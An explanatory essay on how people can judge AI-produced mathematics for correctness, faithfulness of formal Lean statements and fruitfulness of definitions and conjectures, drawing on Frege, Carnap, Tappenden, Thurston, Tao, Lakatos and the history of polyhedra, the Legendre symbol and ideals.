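# How humans can supervise AI-made mathematics and theory when the question is what is fruitful

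## What is left to judge once a proof has been checked?

The basic forms of mathematical work are definitions, conjectures, theorems and proofs. A definition fixes what a word means, such as defining a *prime* as a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. A conjecture is a statement that someone thinks is true but no one has proved. A proof is a chain of reasoning from accepted assumptions to a statement, which is then called a theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem, despite its name, was a conjecture for about 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s.

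Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce all of these, and the people who supervise them have to decide what to accept, which involves three separate questions. Is a result *correct*, meaning that it follows from its stated assumptions? Is it *faithful*, meaning that the formal version expresses what its author meant? Is a definition or conjecture *fruitful*, meaning that it will lead to further theorems, explanations, connections or uses? A computer can settle correctness almost completely. Faithfulness takes a careful human reader, with some help from software. Fruitfulness is harder to judge, because most of the evidence appears only after other people have tried to build on the idea.

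### What a proof assistant certifies

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Most of the recent AI work uses one called Lean, in which definitions, statements and proofs are all computer code. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A person or an AI system writes the statement and then applies commands called tactics, each of which closes the current goal or replaces it with new ones. The proof is complete when no goals remain. Typing "sorry" postpones a step by closing a goal without proving it, so a finished proof must contain no sorry. Lean's core, called the kernel, does the final check against the rules of logic.

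Most Lean proofs draw on Mathlib, the main shared library of definitions and theorems for Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, many of them from current research. The collection uses Lean largely because so many advanced problems can't be stated without Mathlib's definitions.

The kernel gives a strong but not quite absolute guarantee, and only that a proof establishes its formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let one tactic report success without a properly checked theorem behind it. At least three claimed proofs from an AI prover depended on this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed. For practical purposes, a supervisor with an up-to-date Lean and a strict list of permitted assumptions can treat correctness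 as settled.

Checking a formal proof does not check the ordinary-language explanation that usually comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the correct factors. This proved the theorem, but the original argument was still wrong. Bastounis and colleagues found related mismatches in OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. For example, one estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. They do not say that the paper's argument is wrong. The theorem stands,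 but the Lean check does not cover the written argument, which is what most mathematicians will read.

Lean also does not check whether a result is new, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, points out.

### Proving the wrong statement

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three similar-looking Lean versions of the sentence "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". (On the number line, a compact set is bounded and includes its own endpoints, such as the interval from 0 to 1.) One version is right. Another omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point, which makes the statement false, since a function on an empty set has no maximum. The third reverses the order of "there is" and "for every". The original sentence means that there is a single point x where the function is at least as high as at every other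 point y. The reversed version means only that for each y there is some x where the function is at least as high, which is always true because x can be y itself. Lean would immediately accept a proof of this version, even though the proof would have nothing to do with maxima.

The same thing happens with research problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators posed over 1,200 open problems that Thomas Bloom has catalogued online. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated them ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible reading. Problem 125 starts with the numbers whose base-3 form uses only the digits 0 and 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on) and the numbers whose base-4 form does the same (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17 and so on). The question is whether the sums of one number from each set have positive *density*, meaning roughly that they make up a positive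 share of all whole numbers.

The answer depends on what density means. The *natural density* of a set S is the limit, as N grows, of the share of the first N numbers that belong to S. Some sets have no natural density because this share never settles to a limit. Every set has a *lower density*, which is the lowest value the share keeps coming close to (the limit inferior), and an *upper density*, which is the highest such value.

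Tsoukalas and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran an AI agent on problem 125, and it found a logically valid proof that took "density" to mean natural density. But on that reading, a set can fail to have positive density merely because the limit does not exist, which is little evidence of how thinly its members are spread. The problem's wording was then changed to "lower density", and the agent proved that the lower density is zero. Problem 741(i) followed the same course, with "upper density" as the correction. No check inside Lean could have flagged the first version of either problem, because both are valid mathematics.

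Slips like these are common. Firsching and colleagues count 291 that contributors have fixed in their collection. In close to half of them, the formal version misrepresented the source. One definition was supposed to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it required an odd coefficient for every power of x, including those above the polynomial's highest power. Those coefficients are all 0, which is even, so no polynomial qualified. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over five widely used sets of Lean problems and their variants and got 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a machine-checkable demonstration of a defect. Those counts include overlapping copies of the same problems, so they can't be read as error rates.

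Even so, a supervisor can often get evidence about faithfulness early. A theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof, and someone who knows the subject can read it. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* also attach small test theorems to new definitions, and a test that simply exhibited one polynomial with odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition. It also helps if someone other than the prover fixes the formal statement in advance. OpenAI's formal statement for Navier–Stokes came from that public collection, with only technical adjustments.

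Some errors get past the checks. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes an AI agent that left out a condition at the end of a long textbook definition it was translating. The early checks missed the omission, but the agent kept failing to prove a later theorem and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert could then trace the failure to the missing condition.

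Checking a proof's logic leaves much to judge, as DeepMind's figures from an earlier sweep of Erdős problems show. Its staff graded 200 AI-written candidate solutions and judged 63 technically correct, but *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites only 13 of the 200, or 6.5 percent, as "meaningfully correct". Joseph Myers observed in February in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2026) that formalization could help separate the 63 from the 137 flawed solutions, but would do much less to decide whether what the 63 had proved was interesting.

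### A legitimate definition with nothing to offer

In *Definitions, Definitions, Do We Need Them?*, the computer scientist Richard Lipton (2010) gives an example of a definition that is formally correct but worthless. A *special prime* is a prime p for which p + 2 and p + 4 are also prime. The only special prime is 3, which qualifies because 3, 5 and 7 are all prime. To see why there are no others, consider the remainder when p is divided by 3. If it is 0, then p is a multiple of 3; if it is 1, then p + 2 is; if it is 2, then p + 4 is. One of the three numbers is therefore always a multiple of 3, and since it is also prime, it must be 3. Because p is at least 2, both p + 2 and p + 4 are greater than 3, so p must be 3.

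A person could write this definition in a line of Lean that expresses exactly what Lipton meant, and Lean would confirm the theorem that 3 is the only special prime. But there is nothing more to study about special primes, because the term refers only to the number 3.

Lipton remarks that a definition cannot be "wrong", though it can be "silly". A definition makes no claim about numbers. It records a decision to use a word in a certain way, so a proof has nothing to confirm or refute. Mathematicians can also, in principle, do without it. "There are infinitely many primes" amounts to saying that for every x there is a prime p larger than x. Replace the word "prime" by its meaning and the statement becomes:

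∀x ∃p > x: p > 1 and ∀y ∀z (p = y·z → y = 1 or z = 1)

If a defined word such as "prime" is replaced by its definition throughout a proof, the proof becomes longer and harder to read but still works. A definition of this sort therefore never makes a statement in the old vocabulary provable that was not provable before. (Adding a new symbol together with new axioms can do more, as one reader of Lipton's post pointed out.) So there is no logical reason to prefer "prime" to "special prime", since both are permissible definitions. "Prime" is worth keeping because it shortens a great many arguments and has led people to questions they would not otherwise have asked.

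Competent work can also be useless, even if every theorem in it could pass a proof assistant. Lipton retells a story, possibly a legend, about a Princeton student whose thesis was about functions f satisfying |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K·|x − y|^α for some α greater than 1. The student had proved many neat results about them. A visiting professor asked for one example that was not constant, and there are none. Dividing both sides by |x − y| gives a right-hand side that shrinks to zero as y approaches x, so the slope of f is zero everywhere and f is constant.

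In both examples, a short proof shows that the definition is barren. It is hard to imagine a proof that a definition is fruitful, because fruitfulness depends on theorems nobody has stated yet and on what people will choose to do with the definition.

### When checking is easier than producing

AI safety researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods meant to let people supervise AI work that they could not easily judge unaided. These methods commonly assume that checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes some time, but checking that 89 × 97 gives 8,633 takes one multiplication. When the assumption holds, a supervisor with less skill or time than the system can still catch its mistakes.

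Formal proof fits the assumption about as well as anything does. Tsoukalas and colleagues let their agent make up to 3,000 rounds of attempts on each of 353 Erdős problems, and it solved nine. Lean checked the proofs, so the human experts only had to confirm that nine statements meant what they should. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) treats theorem proving as the purest case of research with a built-in checker, and asks what could serve as the checker in fields that have none.

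A definition can be harder to judge than to write. An AI system can write one in seconds, but other people may need years to find out whether it was worth having. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes a preprint of his that was never formally published. He says its real innovation was the language that made its main theorem possible, especially two definitions, and that this language later appeared in a 700-page book on Garside theory, a branch of algebra that grew out of the study of braids. A referee could have checked the theorem in the preprint, but could not have known that a later book would use its language.

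An expert can sometimes tell early whether a checked proof will be useful for later work. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) had AI agents formalize Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a standard result in algebraic geometry. They wrote the theorem statement by hand, using only definitions already in Mathlib, so that the agents could not make the theorem trivial by inventing convenient ones. The first complete proof took nine working days and ran to about 5,000 lines. One of the two researchers, a Lean expert, then spent a week reviewing it as a possible library contribution and judged that only one of the 62 definitions the agents had introduced was done properly. Most served only the proof at hand. One construction, for example, covered only abelian groups, although the idea applies much more widely. Anyone who needed the general version would have to rebuild it or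 laboriously transfer results to it. Two weeks of revision in response to the review improved the theorem statements but not the definitions.

Ilin and Nugent explain the difference by what the agents could check. A request to generalize a particular theorem has a clear finishing point, whereas they say a good definition is one that future work can use without trouble, including work nobody has begun. Their figure comes from one project and one reviewer, who was also an author, so it is not a general failure rate. Still, the reviewer reached a verdict in a week, which is evidence against the idea that people can only wait and see. But the reviewer was judging familiar objects against Mathlib's established conventions, and an expert has much less to go on when judging a concept unlike any existing one. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) test AI systems on research problems in *First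 Proof Second Batch*. They hold that finding good conjectures and definitions matters at least as much as proving things, but say that they have no concrete proposals yet for measuring it.

This became pressing in 2026, when proofs became cheap. The agent built by Tsoukalas and colleagues solved Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. In August, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) singled out 68 open Erdős problems as especially interesting and difficult, and 17 of them have since been solved. As proofs get cheaper, more of a supervisor's work is deciding which statements and definitions deserve the effort.

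## What makes a definition or a conjecture fruitful?

To decide which definitions deserve effort, a supervisor needs some idea of what makes a definition fruitful. The German logician Gottlob Frege raised this question in the 1880s, and philosophers and mathematicians have given several answers since. Any decent answer should at least explain why, in Lipton's example, "prime" is worth having and "special prime" is not.

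### Frege: definitions that proofs need

In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), Frege called a definition completely worthless if omitting it would "leave no link missing in the chain of proofs". He wanted to show that arithmetic follows from logic alone, so he needed a definition of number from which he could prove the familiar facts about numbers.

Schirn's *Frege on the Purpose and Fruitfulness of Definitions* sets out Frege's view of which definitions are likely to be fruitful. Frege thought little of definitions that only join existing concepts with "and" or "or", and compared them to marking off a new area on a map using lines already there. "Special prime" is defined this way, as the overlap of three conditions. He thought better of definitions such as that of a continuous function, which combine known concepts using "every", "not" and "if" and so draw new boundaries. Frege wrote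 that conclusions are contained in these definitions as plants are in seeds, not as beams are in a house, and nobody can see in advance what will follow from them.

This fits Lipton's pair well, because the definition of "prime" uses "every" and "if". But the form of a definition is not a reliable guide to its fruitfulness. The Princeton student's definition had the form Frege approved of, since it required functions to satisfy an inequality for every x and every y, but it was still barren.

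The remark about missing links has a different problem, which is that Frege also required every definition to be *eliminable*. "Prime" is eliminable because a proof that uses the word still works when the word is written out in full. If every definition is like this, then every definition is worthless by Frege's own test. One could loosen the test and count a link as missing whenever a proof uses the term, but then nearly every definition passes. Schirn thinks that Frege gave up the earlier view. By 1903 Frege was writing that a definition only abbreviates a complex content with a short sign, and that a definition meant to do more is "logical sleight of hand".

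Boddy (2021), in *Frege on the Fruitfulness of Definitions*, offers a reading on which Frege is consistent. Frege used definitions both to explain concepts and to supply abbreviations inside a system of proofs. On this reading, a fruitful definition does both, and it can do so only if someone uses it to prove sentences containing the defined term. Frege's treatment of number is an example. According to Boddy's companion paper, *Frege's unification*, the 1884 book analysed what numbers are, and Frege's later *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* used essentially the same definitions as abbreviations in formal proofs. Without the definition of number, the long logical formulas in the later work would still be provable, but nothing would connect them with numbers, so Frege would no longer have proved any law of arithmetic.

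This test is sensible for a definition meant to capture an existing idea, but less useful when the concept is new. "Special prime" had no earlier meaning to explain, but neither did many new terms that turned out to be valuable.

### Carnap: concepts that help to state laws

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term *explication* for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one for some theoretical purpose. He thought the new concept should be exact, fruitful, reasonably simple and similar enough to the original. By "fruitful" he meant useful for formulating many universal statements, which are laws in the sciences and theorems in logic. Temperature, for example, is fruitful because it occurs in many physical laws, including the one that relates the pressure and volume of a gas.

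"Prime" passes this test easily, but so does "special prime" if one just counts statements, since every special prime is less than 4, less than 5, and so on forever. The philosopher Jamie Tappenden points out in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, though not against Carnap by name, that any theorem has infinitely many consequences, most of them trivial. From A, for instance, one can infer "A and A". Only significant consequences should count, and Carnap's formula does not pick those out. This matters more when an AI system can produce checked theorems by the thousand, because a supervisor who rewarded the number of theorems about a new concept would get many trivial ones like those about special primes.

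Later philosophers tried to repair the account. Philip Kitcher proposed that a fruitful concept helps scientists answer significant questions. He did so partly because biology and the earth sciences have few universal laws to count. In a more recent version, a new concept is fruitful to the extent that adopting it would help investigators towards the theoretical goals they adopt it for, such as explaining something or sorting objects in a principled way.

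The main example is the word "planet". Astronomers once defined it by little more than a list of nine bodies. Then they found Eris, an object beyond Neptune that resembles Pluto, and the list gave them no way to decide whether Eris belonged on it. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union considered a draft definition under which a planet orbits the Sun and is massive enough for its own gravity to have made it round. This would have admitted both Pluto and Eris. The definition it adopted also requires a planet to have cleared its neighbourhood of debris, which excludes both.

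Astronomers can check whether the extra condition was a good idea by dividing a body's mass by the total mass of everything else in its neighbourhood. The result is more than 5,000 for each of the eight planets, but 0.07 for Pluto, 0.1 for Eris and 0.33 for the largest asteroid. The gap exists because the eight planets swept up or scattered nearly everything around them as the solar system formed, while the other bodies stopped growing before they could. The Union said it wanted a classification that reflected current understanding, and by that standard the adopted definition was better than the draft. Astronomers could work this out without waiting decades to see who used the word.

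The account's weakness is that it judges a definition by the goals of whoever wrote it. "Special prime" would be an excellent concept for someone whose goal was to name the primes that begin a run of three primes spaced two apart. Supporters of the account can reply that this goal is not worth having, but then they are judging the goal and not the concept. The account is still some progress, because a supervisor can ask for the goal before looking at the definition.

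### Tappenden and the Legendre symbol

Tappenden begins by observing that mathematicians often talk about looking for the "right" or "proper" definition of something, and regard finding it as an advance in knowledge, much like proving a theorem. Tappenden proposes that a definition's consequences are significant when they help to answer a pressing "why?" question, though this is only a partial answer. The main example is a piece of notation from number theory that at first looks like mere shorthand.

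A number n is a *square modulo* a prime p if some whole number squared leaves the same remainder as n when divided by p. Squaring 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and dividing by 7 leaves the remainders 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1, so the nonzero squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4. For an odd prime p, the *Legendre symbol* (n/p), which is not a fraction, records the answer to the question "is n a square modulo p?":

- (n/p) = 1 if n is a square modulo p and is not a multiple of p
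- (n/p) = −1 if n is not a square modulo p
- (n/p) = 0 if n is a multiple of p

The law of *quadratic reciprocity* concerns two different odd primes, p and q. It relates the question of whether p is a square modulo q to the question of whether q is a square modulo p. The two answers are the same unless both primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, in which case they are opposite. With the Legendre symbol, the whole law fits on one line:

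(p/q) · (q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)(q−1)/4)

For example, 3 and 7 both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The number 3 is not a square modulo 7, so (3/7) = −1. Dividing 7 by 3 leaves 1, which is a square, so (7/3) = 1. The product is −1. On the right-hand side, the exponent is 2 × 6 / 4 = 3, and (−1)³ is also −1.

For 5 and 11, (5/11) = 1 because 4² = 16 leaves remainder 5 when divided by 11. Dividing 11 by 5 leaves remainder 1, which is 1², so (11/5) = 1 as well. The product is 1, and the exponent is 4 × 10 / 4 = 10, so (−1)¹⁰ is also 1.

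The law of quadratic reciprocity connects remainders on division by a prime p with remainders on division by another prime q, and there is no obvious reason why the two should be related. Carl Friedrich Gauss published the first proof in 1801 and eventually found eight. Mathematicians have since produced more than 200, because they wanted to understand why the law is true.

One could object that the symbol contributes nothing to this. The law was originally stated in separate cases, and the one-line version only looks simpler because the symbol's definition now contains those cases. Tappenden takes this objection seriously and compares such tricks to inventing the concept "is a milkshake or Saturn" to get a unified theory of milkshakes and Saturn.

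But the symbol has properties that nobody put there for convenience. It depends only on the remainder when n is divided by p, and it respects multiplication, so (mn/p) = (m/p)(n/p). Together with reciprocity, these properties let people work out whether a number is a square modulo p by multiplying the answers to smaller questions. For example, checking directly whether 15 is a square modulo 101 could mean squaring fifty numbers. But (15/101) = (3/101)(5/101), and because 101 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, reciprocity lets us flip both symbols. Then (101/3) = (2/3) = −1 and (101/5) = (1/5) = 1. The product is −1, so 15 is not a square modulo 101. The notation also simplified proofs. Gauss's first proof of reciprocity had eight cases, and in 1858 Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet used a slight extension of the symbol to cut them to two.

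The law proved even more fruitful when mathematicians tried to generalise it. Quanta Magazine recounts that they soon asked whether something similar held for third or fourth powers. For fourth powers, Gauss had to extend the whole numbers to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is a square root of −1. Every such enlargement of the number system raised new questions about what should count as a whole number or a prime in it. Each enlargement also has a *Galois group*, the collection of its symmetries. Adding a single square root to the fractions gives just two symmetries, one that leaves the root alone and one that changes its sign. They combine as 1 and −1 do under multiplication.

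In the 1920s Emil Artin proved a general reciprocity law that includes the quadratic, cubic and many higher laws as special cases. The law is built on the *Artin symbol*, which assigns to a prime an element of a Galois group. When the Galois group comes from adding one suitable square root to the rational numbers, the Artin symbol is the Legendre symbol. The Legendre symbol's values 1 and −1, which had looked like arbitrary labels for yes and no, turned out to be the two elements of that group. The Langlands program, a major project in current mathematics, is an attempt to generalise Artin's law further.

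Tappenden concludes that the form of a definition does not show whether a concept is artificial. It took mathematical work to find out whether the Legendre symbol is natural. The existence of a generalisation is not enough to show that a concept is natural, since anyone can construct a more general statement that has a given theorem as a special case. The generalisations of reciprocity mattered because they explained the original puzzle and connected parts of mathematics that had seemed to have little in common.

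The example is persuasive, but Tappenden chose it already knowing how it had turned out. A definition's fruitfulness also depends on what it is compared with. In *Definitions in practice*, Coumans and Consoli (2023) cite the philosopher Audrey Yap's conclusion that the Legendre symbol is highly fruitful for proving reciprocity, while the basic notion of two numbers being equal modulo a third is useful much more widely.

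The word "natural" also needs care. In *Conceptual Evaluation*, Pérez Carballo argues against the idea that a concept is good because it matches one of nature's own divisions. If the deepest divisions are those of fundamental physics, this idea seems to imply that physics concepts are better than psychological ones, even for doing psychology. Tappenden avoids most of this problem by looking at mathematical reasons rather than metaphysics. But in *Naturalness in Mathematics*, San Mauro and Venturi (2015) find that what mathematicians call natural changes over time, and that the label is partly a recommendation. When an AI-written paper calls a definition natural, a supervisor should therefore look for the reasons behind the recommendation.

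### Understanding, and the other things mathematicians value

The accounts so far are about what a concept does for theories, but the topologist William Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, argues that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that theorems and definitions are valuable as means to it. People new to computers, he notes, might print out the first 10,000 primes and then realise that they had wanted to understand something and had no use for the list. In his view, if one person proved every theorem in sight but nobody else learned them, the theorems would be wasted.

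As a young mathematician, Thurston proved a series of major theorems about *foliations*, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the subject and advising students not to enter it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Plenty of good questions remained, but the papers were very hard to learn from, and newcomers saw little left to do. When he later turned to three-dimensional spaces, he sent explanatory notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, many of whom ran seminars on the material. AI systems that prove correct and important theorems too quickly could plausibly drive people away from a field, as Thurston's work on foliations did, but on a larger scale.

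*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that Thurston's essay, often quoted as a general philosophy of mathematics, was also a defence. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used Thurston's work as an example. Their reply, *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, praised the essay but warned that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from personal experience. Others might need the written details that Thurston could do without. Neither side had much reason in the 1990s to consider that a definition might help AI provers find many proofs while no person understands it. Such a definition would be fruitful by Carnap's standard but would have achieved nothing yet by Thurston's.

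Terence Tao doubts that any single standard will do. His essay *What is good mathematics?* lists 21 kinds of quality, among them solving a major problem, inventing a technique, unifying earlier results, explaining something well and proposing a productive set of conjectures. These qualities have no obvious ranking, and Tao thinks the right priorities depend on the state of a field. One field may need solutions to its main problems, while another needs a framework to organise its results. A field that pursues only one or two of the qualities can go wrong even while it produces many results, for example by generalising for its own sake. Tao also observes that work that is good in one of these senses tends to lead to work that is good in others. He suggests that this may be the nearest thing to a universal standard, though it is hard to apply without hindsight.

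### Conjectures can be false and fruitful, or true and sterile

Unlike a definition, a conjecture can be false, but a false conjecture can still be fruitful. Tao's main case study includes a good example. An *arithmetic progression* is a run of evenly spaced numbers, such as 5, 8, 11. In 1936 Paul Erdős and Pál Turán studied how many of the numbers up to N one can choose without including a progression of three. Choosing the base-3 numbers from Erdős problem 125 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on), no three of which are evenly spaced, gives roughly N^0.63 numbers. The most ambitious conjecture that came out of this work, which turned out to be false, implied that for some fixed exponent c below 1, no such set has more than N^c numbers once N is large.

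Felix Behrend refuted the conjecture in 1946. For any exponent c below 1, even 0.9999, his construction gives a set with more than N^c members and no three-term progression, for large enough N. The refutation was useful because many elementary methods, if they could prove the weaker conjectures that remained, would also have proved the false one. Mathematicians could therefore stop expecting those methods to work. Decades later, Imre Ruzsa and Endre Szemerédi used Behrend's sets to show that similar methods would also fail for a theorem about triangles in networks.

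One of those weaker conjectures was that every set of whole numbers with positive upper density contains progressions of every length. Szemerédi proved it in 1975, and efforts to find other proofs produced tools that Ben Green and Tao used to prove that the primes contain arbitrarily long progressions. Not all of that progress is due to the false conjecture, but people learned something about the whole problem from its refutation, whereas the first AI proof about Erdős problem 125 mostly showed that a word in the problem's statement was badly chosen.

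A conjecture can be surprising, true and provable, and still lead nowhere. Suppose the Princeton student in Lipton's story had conjectured that all the functions in the thesis are periodic, meaning that their values repeat at regular intervals. That would have seemed a remarkable thing to guess from an inequality. It is true because the functions are all constant, and a constant function repeats at any interval. But anyone who knows that the functions are constant already knows everything about them, so nothing further follows from the conjecture.

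Recognising a good conjecture can also take time. Thurston conjectured that every three-dimensional space of a certain broad kind breaks into pieces with standard geometries. This *geometrization conjecture* became central to the subject, but Thurston recalls that topologists took a while to understand what it meant and why it was relevant to them. Most of them had regarded the geometry it relied on as a side branch of mathematics.

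### What a supervisor can see at once

A supervisor who received the Legendre symbol in 1798, the year Adrien-Marie Legendre introduced it, could have seen some of its merits within a day. It separates the numbers from 1 to p − 1 into two equal groups, those that are squares modulo p and those that are not, so there are plenty of instances of each. It turns a law with several cases into a single equation. It is multiplicative, and it makes certain calculations much quicker. It also bears on a question that mathematicians already wanted to answer. By contrast, "special prime" has one instance, simplifies nothing and answers no existing question.

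Other evidence came much later, with Dirichlet's shorter proof appearing after sixty years and the Artin symbol after well over a century. Nobody inspecting the definition in 1798 could have seen a Galois group in it. The slowest sign of fruitfulness is that a concept becomes part of what every student in the field learns. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) describes a 2026 lecture in which Tao calls this stage "canonicalization" and includes it among those that still need sustained human involvement.

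The early signs are therefore more useful for ruling out barren definitions than for identifying great ones, because many modest definitions pass the same checks. One of the 13 mathematicians whom Coumans and Consoli interviewed contrasted two definitions involving *Lipschitz functions*, which satisfy |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K·|x − y| for some constant K. The definition of a Lipschitz function introduces a concept, while a definition such as "let X be the space of Lipschitz functions with constant less than 5" only saves some writing. Another mathematician said that a definition in her own article was useful there, but that she did not expect it to be used widely, as "vector space" is. Such local definitions are still useful, and a supervisor has no reason to reject them.

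Some early signs of fruitfulness are also much easier to manufacture than others. An AI system can easily prove more theorems about its new concept, or generalize it in ways nobody needs. It is harder to use the concept to shorten proofs that other people wrote before it existed, or to answer a question they had already posed. Thurston's standard suggests another check, which takes hours instead of decades. An expert who has read the work can try to explain the new idea to a colleague and see whether the colleague can then use it.

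## How did mathematicians settle which definition to keep?

The Legendre symbol had no serious rival, but mathematicians have often had several definitions of what was supposed to be one idea, or several tools for one job, and have had to choose which to build on. Five episodes show what evidence they had, how long the choice took and what settled it.

### Polyhedra: look at the proof

A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) retold the later history of the formula as a classroom dialogue in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, with the real events in the footnotes.

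René Descartes had come very close to Euler's formula a century earlier. He knew that the faces of a polyhedron have 2F + 2V − 4 angles in total, and that this is twice the number of edges. Combining the two facts gives the formula, but Descartes never did so. Lakatos's explanation is that Descartes was still thinking about angles and faces, while Euler had chosen to count corners, edges and faces.

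In 1811 Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave a proof. If the polyhedron is hollow and made of rubber, we can cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. This gives a network with one face fewer, so V − E + F should now be 1. We then draw diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. Next we remove the triangles one by one from the outside, in a suitable order. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or one corner, two edges and one face, so the total still doesn't change. The last triangle has V − E + F = 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

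Many mathematicians thought that this settled the matter, but there were counterexamples:

| Solid | V − E + F | Who raised it against the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler's star polyhedron, with 12 five-pointed stars as faces | 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 | Poinsot, 1809 |
| A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | Lhuilier, 1812–13 |
| A square picture frame with mitred corners | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | Lhuilier, 1812–13 |
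| Two tetrahedra joined along an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | Hessel, 1832 |
| Two tetrahedra joined at a corner | 7 − 12 + 8 = 3 | Hessel, 1832 |

Simon Lhuilier got the idea for the hollow cube from a friend's mineral collection, in which some crystals had other crystals inside them.

One response was to change the definition. In 1794 Adrien-Marie Legendre had defined a polyhedron as a solid bounded by flat faces, which includes the hollow cube. In 1865 August Möbius required that exactly two faces meet at each edge and that any two faces be connected by a path that avoids the corners. This excludes the joined tetrahedra. In 1890 Ernest de Jonquières excluded the picture frame by requiring that every point lie on some plane that cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon. Lakatos calls this strategy *monster-barring*. A pupil in the dialogue sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything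 with V − E + F = 2, which would make the formula true by definition and leave nothing to investigate.

The other response was to ask where the proof goes wrong. The hollow cube and the picture frame both fail at Cauchy's first step, because their surfaces cannot be stretched flat after one face is removed. The remedy is to state in the theorem that it covers only polyhedra that pass this step. Lakatos calls a concept found in this way *proof-generated*. The philosopher David Corfield (2009), in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist*, quotes the rest of the method, which is to check whether the new concept also appears in the proofs of other theorems and to treat the old counterexamples as examples of something new.

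This worked very well for polyhedra. The condition picks out surfaces that can be deformed into a sphere. A closed surface with g tunnels satisfies V − E + F = 2 − 2g, provided that none of its faces has a hole. The picture frame has one tunnel, which gives 0. Even Kepler's star polyhedron fits if we treat its faces as self-crossing pentagons. It is then a surface with four tunnels, which gives 2 − 8 = −6.

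No one judging a new definition in 1813 could have foreseen the study of surfaces that grew out of this, but they could have asked whether the definition did anything besides protect the formula. De Jonquières's rule does badly by that test. Lakatos points out that it also excludes some dented polyhedra that are sphere-like and satisfy the formula. De Jonquières was still using definitions to exclude counterexamples nearly 80 years after Lhuilier's paper, and no one ever ruled against him. Topologists wanted a theory of surfaces, and defining a polyhedron as a kind of surface suited that purpose.

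Lakatos calls the dialogue "distilled" history, and it is tidier than what happened. He credits Philipp Seidel with discovering the method in the 1840s, while examining Cauchy's proof that a limit of continuous functions is continuous. The functions x, x², x³ and so on are continuous between 0 and 1, but their limit is 0 everywhere except at x = 1, where it is 1. Seidel found the hidden assumption in the proof, which became the concept of *uniform convergence*. Corfield thinks it odd to date the method so late, when so much mathematics had already been done, and doubts that any simple recipe describes how mathematicians change their concepts. The other four episodes support his doubt, since a faulty proof didn't decide any of them.

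### Ideals: two repairs for the same failure

A whole number factors into primes in only one way, apart from the order. Nineteenth-century number theorists found that larger number systems can lose this property. In the system of numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers,

6 = 2 · 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

None of these four factors breaks down further. The *norm* of a + b√−5 is a² + 5b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. The four factors have norms 4, 9, 6 and 6, so if any of them split, the pieces would have norm 2 or 3. But a² + 5b² is never 2 or 3 for integers a and b.

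Ernst Kummer met this problem in the 1840s in systems built from the solutions of xⁿ = 1. He assumed that there were further factors, which he called ideal numbers, and gave tests for when an ordinary number is divisible by one. Applied to √−5, the idea is to replace √−5 by 1 or −1 and look at remainders. This makes sense because 1 and −5 leave the same remainder when divided by 2, and also when divided by 3. There are three ideal factors:

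- P divides a + b√−5 if a + b is even
- Q divides it if a − b is a multiple of 3
- Q′ divides it if a + b is a multiple of 3

Adding a rule for counting repeated factors gives 2 = P·P, 3 = Q·Q′, 1 + √−5 = P·Q and 1 − √−5 = P·Q′. Both factorisations of 6 become P·P·Q·Q′, so factorisation is unique again.

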